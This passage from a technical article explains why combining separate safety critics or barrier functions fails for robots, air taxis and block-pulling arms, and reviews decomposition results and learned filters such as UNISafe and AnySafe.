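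Smoothing makes the filter's output better behaved but does not resolve any conflict. A smooth minimum of the critics' scores with κ = 10 lowers the car's best combined score from −0.15 to about −0.22. In the corridor, it lowers the score for entering from 1 to 0.93, and the robot still enters. Smoothing can also create a conflict. If the best action scores 0.05 with both critics, the smooth minimum is about −0.02, so the filter rejects an action that passes both critics.

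Molnar and Ames state that a valid barrier function for each hazard does not guarantee an action that satisfies all of them. They give an exact condition for when such an action exists. In their setting, each constraint is a constant plus a term proportional to the action. Whenever the action cancels out of a sum of the constraints with nonnegative weights, that sum must be at least zero.

The car fails this test with equal weights, because its two scores always add up to −0.3.

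The condition also assumes that actions can be arbitrarily large. For the faster car from earlier, the front critic gives −1.5 − a. Considered alone, this constraint passes the test, because no positive weight cancels the a term. An acceleration of −1.5 would satisfy it, but the brakes can only reach −1.

### When separate values are enough

The minimum is exact when each hazard has its own controls. Suppose control u₁ affects only hazard 1 and control u₂ affects only hazard 2. The best plans for u₁ and u₂ can then be combined into one plan that achieves both separate values. For example, a warehouse might have two independent carts that each have to avoid their own wall. When the hazards share a control, as the wall and the truck share the car's accelerator and brake, the two best plans may require different settings.

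Chen and colleagues worked out when separate results give the joint result exactly:

| Failure | Controls | At one fixed moment | At any time up to a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either hazard | Shared | No | No |
| Either hazard | Separate | Yes | Yes |
| Both hazards at once | Shared | Yes | No |
| Both hazards at once | Separate | Yes | No |

A filter with one critic per hazard normally falls in the top row of this table, which is the least favorable case. These results also do not account for outside disturbances. If a disturbance affects both parts of the system, the exact results become conservative approximations.

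Controls that look separate can still be linked. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues) considers a point in the plane whose eastward and northward speeds have separate controls but whose total speed is limited. If the limit is 1, and avoiding one hazard requires full speed east while avoiding another requires full speed north, the point can reach only about 0.71 in each direction at once. Many robots have such limits because their motors often share one battery.

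The result can still be exact in some states when controls are shared. *Synthesizing Control Lyapunov-Value Functions for High-Dimensional Systems Using System Decomposition* (Gong, Jeong and Herbert, 2024) checks this state by state. It deals with bringing a system to rest, and lower values are better in its convention, so its maximum corresponds to the minimum here.

From a given state, their algorithm finds the control settings with which each subsystem can still reach its own best value. If these sets overlap, it applies a setting from the overlap, moves the system forward one time step and checks again. If the sets overlap at every step, the combined value is exact for the starting state. Otherwise, the algorithm cannot guarantee that the value is exact.

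This test is stricter than necessary. Suppose moderate braking gives the highest possible front score, 0.3, and a rear score of 0.8, while the highest possible rear score is 1.2, at full throttle. The two best actions differ, but the lower of the two highest scores is 0.3, and if one plan after braking can keep both margins at 0.3 or above, the minimum is exact. He and colleagues prove a condition that allows for this. The combined value is correct if and only if some permitted pair of control plans achieves it, so the score for the less urgent hazard can be below its maximum.

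They use this to find the faulty states. They choose the actions that best avoid the more urgent hazard and check how far the value for the other hazard falls. If it falls below the value for the urgent hazard, the minimum is wrong. For the car, the separate values are 0.5 in front and 1.2 behind. Full braking lowers the rear value to −0.8, which is below 0.5, so the car's state is one of the faulty ones.

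He and colleagues call every such state a leaking corner, even if the minimum has the wrong value but the right sign. Their definition is broader than the one used here.

Their algorithm then recomputes the value in the faulty states with the full equation and continues to neighbouring states until the values stop changing. In examples with two and six state variables, the repaired values matched those from a direct computation. This is essentially the repeated joint update from the corridor example, applied only to the states that need it. However, the algorithm requires known dynamics and a grid. A learned critic has no grid, and changing its output in one state also changes its output in others.

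### Goals as well as hazards

Most machines also have something to achieve, and Sharpless and colleagues recently found exact ways to break up such tasks. They describe tasks in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "always avoid the wall" and "eventually reach the charger", and prove four rules for replacing part of a task with its value. The first allows any "or" to be split, because choosing the best plan and choosing the best option are both maxima. The second applies to "stay safe until a later task begins" and replaces the later task with its value. The third covers tasks that start at the next time step. The fourth covers "and", but only if one of the two sides does not depend on what the system does.

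Ordinary "and" is missing from the list, for the same reason that the minimum fails. Sharpless and colleagues get round this by rewriting the task. Suppose a drone has to visit goals 1 and 2 in either order. Let r_i(s) be positive at goal i, and let R_i(s) be the value of reaching goal i from s. The drone should then aim for states where the following number is positive:

max{ min{r₁(s), R₂(s)}, min{r₂(s), R₁(s)} }

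The drone should reach one goal at a point from which it can still reach the other. The minimum is harmless here because r₁(s) depends only on the drone's current position, so only R₂(s) depends on later actions. If N goals can be visited in any order, the method needs a value for each set of remaining goals, or up to 2^N values. For ten goals, that is about a thousand.

This does not solve the problem of several hazards. Sharpless and colleagues merge the hazards into one condition before computing anything, because "always avoid hazard 1 and always avoid hazard 2" means the same as "always avoid both". That is correct, but it amounts to computing a joint value, and none of their rules builds that value from two finished safety critics.

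They also trained neural networks on such tasks, with one network for all the values and another for all the controllers. In simulation, the method had higher success rates than the alternatives they tried and could reliably visit up to 128 targets in a fixed order. On real hardware, a drone and a four-legged robot herded three other drones through a narrow gap. These results are impressive for the training method, but the theorems apply to exact values, which the networks only approximate.

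Another limit, which Sharpless and colleagues acknowledge, is that their equalities become inequalities when outcomes are random and the values are averages. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two hazards occurs, and each hazard's margin is −1 if it occurs and 1 if not. Each margin averages 0, but the lower of the two is always −1, so the minimum of the averages is greater than the average of the minimum.

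A controller can also fail by acting greedily on an exact value. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two states, 0 and 1, that can move to either at any time and must eventually reach 1. Staying at 0 always has the highest possible value, because the system could still move to 1 afterwards. A controller that picks any action with the highest value may therefore stay at 0 for ever. The paper fixes this by making the controller finish in the shortest time that still achieves the best value. In the paper's filter for such tasks, the value also depends on what the system has done so far.

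### Goals against an opponent

Reachability methods often represent disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and other people as an opponent who picks the worst one. Some decompositions that are otherwise exact then become inexact, and their results can be too pessimistic.

Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions*, give an example in which a drifting object has to pass through two goal regions. If the opponent pushes it left, it passes goal 1 and then goal 2. If the opponent pushes it right, the order is reversed. The object passes both goals either way, but neither order is guaranteed, so the value for each order is zero or below, and taking the better of the two values suggests that the task may fail. Taking the better value is exact when there is no opponent, because the system then chooses the order. The formula for the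 drone's two goals works with or without an opponent because it does not fix an order in advance.

Hirsch and colleagues prove a similar result for reaching a goal while permanently avoiding a hazard. In their example, a drug must reach enough total exposure in the blood without ever reaching a toxic concentration in the kidneys. A standard calculation checks for toxicity only until the treatment goal is met, so it can approve a dose that poisons the kidneys afterwards. The remedy is to compute the safety value for the kidneys first, then count the goal as met only in states where that value is positive. The method remains exact when an opponent interferes with how fast the drug moves through the body.

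A more general version covers any task in which the system has to reach a goal under some constraint and then do something else. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, prove that one can replace the remaining task with its value if a monotonicity condition holds. The condition is that obeying the constraint until time t and then doing the remaining task never becomes easier as t gets later. Visiting more goals before a fixed deadline satisfies this, because starting later leaves less time.

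Their counterexample can be pictured as a boat without an engine that starts at position 0 and is moved by the current at most 1 unit per hour in either direction. The boat has to pass a checkpoint and then be anywhere on the water between hours 4 and 5. The checkpoint is open at positions below 1.5 between hours 1 and 2, and at positions below 2.75 between hours 3 and 4. Once the boat has passed the checkpoint, it must not be at position 1.5 or below between hours 2 and 3.

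According to the decomposed calculation, the current can make the boat fail. If the boat checks in early, the current can carry it back into the forbidden zone. If it waits, the current can carry it beyond 2.75 before the checkpoint reopens. But the current cannot do both, because a boat that is at 1.5 or below at some point between hours 2 and 3 is at 2.5 or below at hour 3, when the ban is over and it can check in. A boat that stays above 1.5 throughout that hour can count its early check-in.

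The calculation is wrong because it assumes a separate worst-case current after each possible check-in, whereas the boat actually follows a single course. The monotonicity condition fails because the ban expires, so the remaining task is easier for a boat that checks in later.

Either-or tasks raise a similar difficulty, because an opponent may be able to block either option alone but not both at once. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless et al., 2026) therefore computes a single value for tasks that the system can complete either by reaching a goal before a deadline or by being in a given region at the deadline.

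## Three aircraft that are safe only in pairs

The forked corridor is an invented example, but Choi and colleagues ran into the same problem when they simulated air taxis, small aircraft that carry passengers across a metropolitan area. Their safety values are not learned, so a badly trained critic cannot be the cause.

The model describes each aircraft by its position in the horizontal plane, its heading and its speed. Once a second, a controller chooses a turn rate of at most 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per second and an acceleration between −1 and 2 metres per second squared. The aircraft cannot stop, because they need a speed of at least 60 knots to stay in the air. Slowing from the usual 110 knots to 60 takes about 26 seconds and 1.1 kilometres. An aircraft with a neighbour a kilometre ahead therefore usually has to turn instead, and its tightest turn at 110 knots has a radius of 566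 metres.

Every pair of aircraft counts as one hazard. The margin is the distance between the two minus the required separation, and the safety value is the lowest future margin if both do their best to stay apart. It depends on five numbers: the relative position in two directions, the difference in heading and the two speeds. One graphics card computed it within an hour. The filter uses this value as a control barrier function. Both aircraft solve the same optimisation, which finds the smallest change to the two proposed actions that keeps the value from falling too fast, and each executes its own action from the solution.

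Two aircraft start close to the edge of the region that the safety value marks as safe, and both reach their goals without coming too close to each other.

Choi and colleagues then add a third aircraft. Aircraft 1 flies east. Aircraft 2 is 1.3 kilometres ahead and 0.3 kilometres to the left, on a course that crosses in front of aircraft 1. Aircraft 3 is 1.3 kilometres ahead and 0.6 kilometres to the right, flying west at minimum speed. If nobody turned, aircraft 1 and 2 would pass about 390 metres apart after 13 seconds, and aircraft 2 and 3 would pass about 50 metres apart some five seconds later. The start is safe according to all three pairwise values, but the aircraft lose the required separation even though they all try to avoid each other.

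Choi and colleagues conclude that the start lies in a leaky corner. One failed run does not quite prove this, because there might have been a safe joint manoeuvre that the pairwise filters did not find. Settling the question would require the joint value, which depends on nine numbers for three such aircraft. *DeepReach* (2020) used a neural network to approximate a nine-dimensional joint value for three vehicles, and found an unsafe region larger than the three pairwise regions combined. But its game was harsher, with one pursuer and two evaders, and errors in the network could account for part of the difference.

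### A conflict that can be checked by hand

*Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications* (Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues, 2019) gives a cleaner example. Aircraft 2 and 3 fly side by side, 0.5 apart, which is exactly the required separation. Aircraft 1 flies toward the middle of the gap from the opposite direction. The minimum speed is 1 and the maximum turn rate is 1, so the tightest turn has a radius of 1.

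Each pair has its own barrier function, based on an escape manoeuvre that an engineer chose in advance. Aircraft 1 and 2 escape each other by both turning right, and aircraft 1 and 3 by both turning left. With v for speed and ω for turn rate (positive to the left), and leaving out a common factor, the two constraints are

−v₁ − v₂ − ω₁ − ω₂ ≥ 0

−v₁ − v₃ + ω₁ + ω₃ ≥ 0

At minimum speed, the first constraint becomes ω₁ + ω₂ ≤ −2, so aircraft 1 and 2 must both turn right as hard as they can. The second becomes ω₁ + ω₃ ≥ 2, so aircraft 1 and 3 must both turn left as hard as they can. Flying faster makes both constraints harder to meet. Aircraft 1 can satisfy either one but not both, just as the car could avoid either the wall or the truck.

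The two constraints conflict only because the aircraft have to keep moving. If they could hover, every speed and turn rate could be zero, and both constraints would hold.

*Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) logs such conflicts separately from single constraints that no action can satisfy.

### At most one neighbour that has to cooperate

The pairwise value in the air-taxi example assumes that both aircraft cooperate. Choi and colleagues therefore compute a second, worst-case value, which assumes that one aircraft does its best to stay clear while the other steers as badly as possible. If the first value is at least zero and the second is negative, the pair is safe only if the other aircraft cooperates.

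An aircraft can provably avoid all its neighbours if every neighbour is safe with cooperation and at most one is in the zone where cooperation is necessary.

For the proof, suppose aircraft 2 is the only neighbour whose cooperation aircraft 1 needs. The two can still stay apart if they coordinate, so aircraft 1 acts only to avoid aircraft 2. Every other neighbour has a worst-case value of at least zero, so it can stay clear of aircraft 1 whatever aircraft 1 does. It can also keep that value from dropping below zero, so the argument still holds a moment later.

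This proof does not quite match the formula for the worst-case value. The proof requires that the *neighbour* can stay clear whatever aircraft 1 does, but the formula measures whether aircraft 1 can stay clear whatever the neighbour does. The two values can differ, for instance when one aircraft is much faster. Requiring both to be at least zero would fix this.

The more serious limit, as Choi and colleagues point out, is that the result protects only one aircraft at a time, and its neighbours may get in each other's way. Suppose aircraft 1 and 2 are close together, as are aircraft 3 and 4, with more room between the pairs. Each aircraft has only one neighbour that needs to cooperate, so all four meet the condition. But the proofs for aircraft 1 and 3 each rely on the other aircraft to stay clear, when both are already busy avoiding their partners.

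*Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Mixed Integer Programming* (2016) uses a central program to decide which vehicle avoids which, and proves that three vehicles stay safe forever if all the pairwise safety levels are nonnegative at the start. This is consistent with the leaky corner because those safety levels leave enough room for one vehicle to keep a pair apart on its own. Three vehicles form three pairs, so each vehicle can look after one, but four vehicles form six pairs, which is too many to cover this way.

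According to Choi and colleagues, the collision-avoidance systems on today's airliners are built on the assumption that a conflict never involves more than two aircraft, and earlier traffic planning normally ensures this. Planning might not be able to ensure it in dense air-taxi traffic.

### The conflict radius

Checking both values for every pair takes a lot of computation, so Choi and colleagues use a distance instead. The conflict radius is the smallest distance r such that any two aircraft at least r apart have a worst-case value of at least zero, whatever their headings and speeds. Beyond this radius, either aircraft can keep the pair apart on its own. The definition also removes the mismatch in the proof, because "any two aircraft" covers both ways of assigning the roles. An aircraft meets the condition if every neighbour is safe with cooperation and at most one is inside the radius.

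The reported radius is 1 metre for small drones with a required separation of 0.5 metres, and 4,600 feet (1,402 metres) for air taxis with a required separation of 2,200 feet (671 metres).

The air-taxi figure looks too small for the definition. Take two aircraft flying head-on at 110 knots, a distance D apart, that both turn right as hard as they can. They fly on circles of radius R = 566 metres, and the closest they get is

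√(D² + (2R)²) − 2R

For D = 1,402 metres this comes to 670 metres, almost exactly the required separation. The published radius is therefore just enough if *both* aircraft turn. If one flies straight on, they will pass about 410 metres apart even if the other turns as hard as it can. The radius seems to apply to cooperating aircraft at cruising speed, not the worst case. This doesn't affect the simulation results below, but the proof supports the training method less than it appears to.

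### Serving the most urgent pair

When several neighbours are near, the filter computes the safety value for each pair and enforces only the constraint with the lowest value, so conflicting constraints can never rule out every action. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues avoids conflicts the same way. Because the filter ignores the other constraints, in a leaky corner it will execute an action that is safe for one pair and possibly disastrous for another.

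The rule also weakens the cooperation that the pairwise value assumes. If aircraft 1 and 2 are each other's most urgent neighbour, they solve the same optimisation and their actions fit together. But if aircraft 2's most urgent neighbour is aircraft 3, aircraft 1 carries out its half of a joint manoeuvre while aircraft 2 does something else.

*Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) gives an exact test for conflicts between constraints in systems with known dynamics. The test takes a weighted average of the constraints and finds the maximum value the vehicles can reach within the limits of their motors. An action that satisfies every constraint exists if and only if no choice of weights makes this maximum negative. Molnar and Ames's condition is similar but assumes unlimited actions. In the three-aircraft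 example of Squires and colleagues, equal weights cancel aircraft 1's turn rate and the maximum is −1, so no action satisfies every constraint.

The weights also show which pairs cause the conflict. In 52 simulated conflicts, relaxing the pair the test identified made the problem solvable 94% of the time. Relaxing the closest pair, or the pair with the lowest barrier value, did so only 4–6% of the time.

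Choi and colleagues' rule keeps the most urgent pair and drops the rest, which is the opposite of relaxing the most urgent pair, so these figures do not show that it fails. They do suggest that it drops far more constraints than necessary, since Sah and Keshavan's conflicts involved between 8 and 78 constraints and dropping one was nearly always enough.

### Training controllers to stay out of crowds

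Since the filter cannot handle a crowd reliably, Choi and colleagues train the controllers to avoid crowds. The controllers learn by reinforcement learning, with rewards for reaching waypoints and a penalty that applies only when at least two neighbours are inside the conflict radius. Each neighbour that is getting closer then adds

(conflict radius − distance) × (distance × closing speed)

Suppose one drone is 0.6 metres away and another 0.8, both approaching at 0.5 metres per second. With a radius of 1 metre, the penalty is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the second drone leaves, the penalty falls to zero rather than 0.12, because the filter can handle a single close neighbour.

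The first half of training uses no filter and no penalty. The filter then starts with a required separation of zero, which gradually increases to its full value. A strict filter from the beginning would stop the controllers from exploring and make them too conservative.

Such penalties can make drones too cautious. In simulations with six drones and three waypoints each, Choi and colleagues also tried penalising every intervention by the filter. With this penalty, drones had several neighbours inside the conflict radius 6.9% of the time, compared with 15.1% under the proposed penalty, but they reached only 1.7 waypoints on average, compared with 2.4.

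Choi and colleagues' filter did best in a test with eight drones, although its controllers were trained with only four. Over 25 runs, near-collisions (distances below the required separation) made up 0.0% of its recorded data, compared with 9.1% for DG-PPO, which learns its barrier function without a model of the drones, and 8.8% for a filter with a standard hand-designed barrier function. With four drones, all three methods had almost no near-collisions. The comparison is a little unfair to DG-PPO because Choi and colleagues' filter uses the exact dynamics.

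Three real drones also flew through two shared waypoints to separate landing spots. The flight took 12.95 seconds with the proposed training and 25.29 seconds with controllers that had trained without the filter. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint that the others were using, so that drone had to come round again. The filter kept the drones safe in both flights, but it interfered less with the proposed training.

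The two air taxi scenarios are a harder test. In one, eight routes merge into a single corridor to San Francisco, and in the other, sixteen aircraft use two crossing corridors. The last column gives the share of the data in which an aircraft had several others inside its conflict radius.

| Scenario | Training | Mean travel time | Near-collisions | Several neighbours close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
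| Merging | No filter, no penalty | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merging | Filter only | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging | Filter and penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing | No filter, no penalty | 987.4 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing | Filter only | 780.5 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Crossing | Filter and penalty | 660.8 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The proposed method was fastest and had the fewest near-collisions in both scenarios. When merging, however, it did not have the lowest share of crowded moments, which the penalty is meant to reduce. This may partly be because longer trips make the same amount of crowded time a smaller percentage. If the percentages apply to travel time, the slower method's 2.4% of 675.6 seconds is about 16 seconds and the proposed method's 3.2% of 450.5 seconds is about 14, so the difference nearly disappears.

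The safety gain is less clear when the corridors cross, where the two rates, 0.056% and 0.058%, are practically the same. Training with the filter but without the penalty more than doubled the near-collisions there. Those controllers may have learned to rely on the filter, which is risky where several aircraft meet.

No method eliminated near-collisions for the air taxis, although the same kind of filter did for the drones. The obvious difference is that a drone can stop in mid-air. The simulation also makes avoiding collisions harder than necessary by keeping all the aircraft at one altitude, since a real air taxi could climb or descend.

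### Gridlock, and vehicles that cannot stop

Machines that can stop have a different problem, deadlock, in which every robot is safe but they block each other and none can continue its task. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, specify how readily each robot yields to each of the others and derive conditions on these preferences that rule out deadlock. Some violation of the barrier constraint remains whatever the settings, because robots cannot brake infinitely hard, so the filter uses a larger safety margin to absorb it.

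*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) presents a filter for road traffic whose optimisation is guaranteed to have a solution, because the filter checks safety along a horizon that ends when all the vehicles have stopped. Air taxis in flight have no such safe end point.

Squires and colleagues instead require every pairwise barrier function to be based on the same manoeuvre, for example all aircraft turning left and continuing to circle. In any state that is safe under all the barrier functions, this one manoeuvre satisfies every constraint, so the acceptable set cannot be empty. The aircraft only have to stay in states from which circling would be safe, and they don't have to circle.

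Unlike separate best plans, one fixed plan for all aircraft is overly cautious, because it may rate a state as unsafe when a better plan would keep it safe. In the example with the gap, if all three aircraft turned left, aircraft 1 and 2 would come within about 0.06 of each other. The shared barrier functions therefore rate that state as already unsafe, and a filter that uses them would have intervened earlier. In a simulation, 20 aircraft started on a circle and flew to the opposite side, and every pair stayed at least the required 5 metres apart. When the shared manoeuvre was to fly straight on, the aircraft had to start pointing 25 degrees off the centre, because otherwise the starting state would have counted as unsafe.

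Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, use a shared plan only when nothing else works. Their learned barrier function covers all the agents jointly instead of in pairs. Each agent knows where the others are but not what they are about to do. It first looks for an action that keeps the whole group safe even if all the others choose the worst possible actions. If just one agent finds such an action, the group satisfies the safety condition for that step.

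An agent that finds no worst-case action switches to a proximity rule, which keeps it close to the action a known safe policy would take. The safe policy satisfies the safety condition with a margin, and each of the M agents may use up to 1/M of it. The safe policy's own action always qualifies, so the agent always has an action to execute. The proximity rule protects the group only if every agent follows it. If no agent has a worst-case action, they all follow it without needing to negotiate.

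"Risk-sensitive" means that the filter gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In place of the average of an uncertain cost C, it uses

(1/β) ln( average of e^(βC) )

If C is 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, its average is 0.1. The formula gives about 0.16 for β = 1 and 0.77 for β = 10, and approaches the worst case of 1 as β grows.

Learning about all the agents at once avoids the problem of states where each pair is safe but the group is not. However, it takes a lot of training data. Lederer and colleagues tested collision avoidance with two, three and four agents. Four agents needed five times as much training data as three, and violations still increased. The researchers say the method suits only small groups.

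Their guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. The probability of staying safe for K steps is at least

(1 − e^(−β(αh + ε))) × (1 − e^(−βε))^(K−1)

where h is the barrier function at the start, and α and ε set how strict the filter is. In the experiments ε is 0, which makes the second factor 0 for any K above 1, so the formula guarantees nothing beyond the first step. They also tuned the size of the proximity zone by hand instead of deriving it from the theory. In the simulations, the filter performed about as well as a centralised one on a task with two agents pulling a shared mass, and the case for it rests on results like these more than on the theorem.

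## Pulling blocks from a tower: known failures against unfamiliar situations

Lederer and colleagues' learned barrier function covers a group of agents at once, but all the agents pose the same kind of danger. Seo and colleagues train a single critic on two very different hazards. Their filter, UNISafe, keeps a robot arm from toppling a tower of blocks and from entering situations that its world model has not learned to predict.

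The second hazard is necessary because a world model can predict escapes that don't exist. In one example, a simulated car drives at constant speed and can only steer, and the training data never show it entering a forbidden rectangle. When the model predicts what happens as the car drives in, the next predicted image shows the car in a safe spot elsewhere. A critic that learns from such sequences gives driving into the rectangle a good score.

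### The combined margin

UNISafe measures how unfamiliar each step is and treats too much unfamiliarity as a failure. Let m(z) be the failure margin, which a classifier computes from the latent z, and let u be the uncertainty of the step that led to z. The combined margin is

min{ m(z), κ(ε − u) }

A step counts as unfamiliar if its uncertainty is above the threshold ε. The scale factor κ is a positive constant that converts uncertainty into the units of the failure margin. The combined margin is negative if a block has fallen, the last step was unfamiliar, or both.

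The safety value is a minimum over time, so the sequence scores below zero if u exceeds ε when the car enters the rectangle, even though the model predicts a safe spot next.

### Measuring disagreement

To estimate u, Seo and colleagues train several small networks (five for the blocks, ten for the car) to predict the next latent. The networks learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Their predictions end up close together where data are plentiful but can differ where there are none.

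Each network predicts a bell curve with a mean and a spread. The disagreement measure, called the Jensen–Rényi divergence, is the entropy of all the curves averaged together minus the average entropy of the single curves, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For two networks that predict one number with the same standard deviation σ and with means a distance d apart, the formula reduces to

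u = ln 2 − ln( 1 + e^(−d²/4σ²) )

If the means are 4 apart and σ is 1, u is about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. If σ is 4 instead, u is about 0.12, because the two predicted distributions are so wide that they mostly overlap. A step with a random outcome, such as nudging a block that may slide either way, therefore doesn't count as unfamiliar just because it is random.

The measure applies to the step, not only to the latent it leads to, because world models tend to turn unfamiliar situations into ordinary-looking latents. Seo and colleagues tested this with the car, using training data in which it never entered the forbidden area. The filter rated 44% of the unsafe states as safe when its detector used only the predicted latent, compared with 5% when it used ensemble disagreement.

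Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold ε by conformal calibration. The calibration compares whole trajectories because the steps within a trajectory depend on each other and so are not exchangeable. For the simulated blocks, they held back 100 trajectories, found the level of disagreement that only 5% of each trajectory's steps exceeded, and set ε to the 96th smallest of these levels. For a new trajectory of the same kind, there is then at least a 95% chance that disagreement is at or below ε in at least 95% of the steps.

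This bounds false alarms, whereas Mootz and colleagues' method bounds missed hazards. Seo and colleagues could not calibrate against missed hazards, because nobody has a sample of the situations that the data leave out. The guarantee therefore does not limit how many unfamiliar steps pass as familiar, and the choice of ε matters a lot. In the car test, raising ε by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states rated safe from 5% to 56%. Lowering it by 0.3 cut that share to 3%, but the filter then recognised only 85% of the safe states instead of 93%.

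### Taking the minimum before training

Seo and colleagues could have trained one critic for falling blocks and another for unfamiliar steps, then used the lower of the two scores. Suppose the arm has pulled a block halfway out, the controller proposes a hard pull, and only two actions are possible. The arm can keep pulling, which the model predicts will bring down the top block, or it can jerk sideways. The model predicts that the tower will stay up if the arm jerks sideways, but that motion never occurs in the data.

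| Action after the hard pull | Failure margin | Uncertainty margin | Lower margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pulling | −1 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Jerk sideways | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If nothing worse happens before or after, a separate failure critic gives the hard pull a score of 1, because the arm can then jerk sideways. A separate uncertainty critic gives it 0.4, because the arm can then keep pulling. Both scores are positive, so a filter that combined the finished critics would allow the hard pull and lead the arm into a leaky corner, as in the forked corridor.

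UNISafe takes the minimum before training, so its joint critic scores an action as safe only if a single continuation avoids both hazards. After the hard pull, the better of the two continuations scores −0.5, which is the joint value, barring learning errors. The critic therefore rejects the hard pull while the arm can still do something else.

### A new hazard needs a new critic

The joint critic covers only the two hazards it was trained on. If someone puts a glass of water next to the tower, adding a separate glass critic to the filter would bring back the corner. To avoid that, the engineer has to add a third term to the combined margin and retrain the critic from scratch. For the block tasks, that means 200,000 training iterations, new labels and possibly new data for the world model.

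The scale factor κ is another drawback, because it can change which action scores highest when every action is bad. It doesn't affect which actions an exact critic would accept at a threshold of 0, since multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign. In the table, κ is 1, and jerking sideways has the least bad score, −0.5. If κ were 4, the jerk would score −2, and bringing down the block would score higher. In their appendix, Seo and colleagues describe a simpler penalty of −κ for every unfamiliar step, however unfamiliar it is. With that penalty, the ranking switches at κ = 1. Either way, the engineer has to decide how much unfamiliarity is as bad as a fallen block, and that choice is hidden inside the critic.

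*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of the retraining by making the hazard an input to the critic. The user supplies an image of what must not happen, such as chocolates lying in the wrong part of a table. The margin increases as the current latent becomes less similar to the latent of that image. During training, any image from the world model's data can serve as the forbidden one, so a single critic learns to avoid many outcomes.

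The raw latents did not measure resemblance well, so Agrawal and colleagues trained an extra network on labelled pairs of images to compare them by what matters for safety. In the car simulation, this raised the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states) from 0.76 to 0.94. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle reached 0.97, so the flexible filter was only slightly less accurate.

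AnySafe also ran on a real arm that swept chocolates across a table. The chocolates were in the forbidden region in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. When the user chose a region between two that fixed filters already covered, AnySafe detected the danger, but none of the three fixed filters did.

Users can also decide after training how close is too close. Agrawal and colleagues prove that subtracting a constant from the margin everywhere subtracts the same constant from the safety value, so changing the threshold has the same effect as retraining. In the car simulation, one critic with thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres gave average closest distances of 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, but 8% to 12% of runs still entered the forbidden area. This shortcut doesn't work for ε in UNISafe, because changing ε shifts the uncertainty margin but not the failure margin.

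AnySafe only partly solves the retraining problem. It handles only images like those in the world model's training data, and it needs detailed labels to learn what counts as similar. It also takes one forbidden image at a time. A user with two could run the critic once for each and take the lower score, but each score would again assume a best effort at avoiding just one of the two failures.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* comes closer to a solution because its critic takes the constraints as text. One instruction can contain several constraints, so the critic can learn their joint value. So far, the critic only partly generalizes to constraints that were not in the training data.

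### Block plucking and Jenga

In the main simulation, an arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block ends up on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 trajectories, some of which ended in failure, then ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
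| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Known failures only | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 14% |
| Both hazards (UNISafe) | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |
| Both hazards, cruder uncertainty measure | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |

Adding the second hazard cut the failure rate from 0.30 to 0.20, but the success rate rose only from 0.68 to 0.72. Most of the reduction in failures came from runs that ended with the block neither plucked nor dropped. That is a good trade if dropping a block is much worse than wasting a minute.

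The last row uses a cruder measure, the variance of the networks' mean predictions, which doesn't separate randomness from lack of knowledge. The filter using it had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe, but 28% of its runs were unfinished. It overrode about half of all steps, many of them probably harmless.

The known-failures filter did worse with a different controller, a diffusion policy trained to imitate 200 safe trajectories. The failure rate was 0.44 without a filter and 0.51 with the known-failures filter, so the filter seems to have increased failures. UNISafe lowered the rate to 0.15, with 0.28 of the runs unfinished. The diffusion policy probably proposed actions that were rare in the world model's data, and a critic without an uncertainty term has little basis for judging such actions.

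The uncertainty term is most useful when the data contain few failures. In one car experiment, the data consisted of 1,000 expert trajectories that contained no failures, plus a varying number of random ones.

| Random trajectories | Balanced accuracy, known failures only | Balanced accuracy, both hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
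| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With no random trajectories, the known-failures filter was no better than guessing. With 500 or more, the second hazard made no difference.

Seo and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower and put them on top. They trained the world model on 720 trajectories, 90 of which ended in failure. They then took 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse and replayed them through each filter. The tower collapsed in 4 replays with UNISafe and in 41 with the known-failures filter, although the known-failures filter had a stricter threshold (0.2 instead of 0.05) to make up for its inflated scores.

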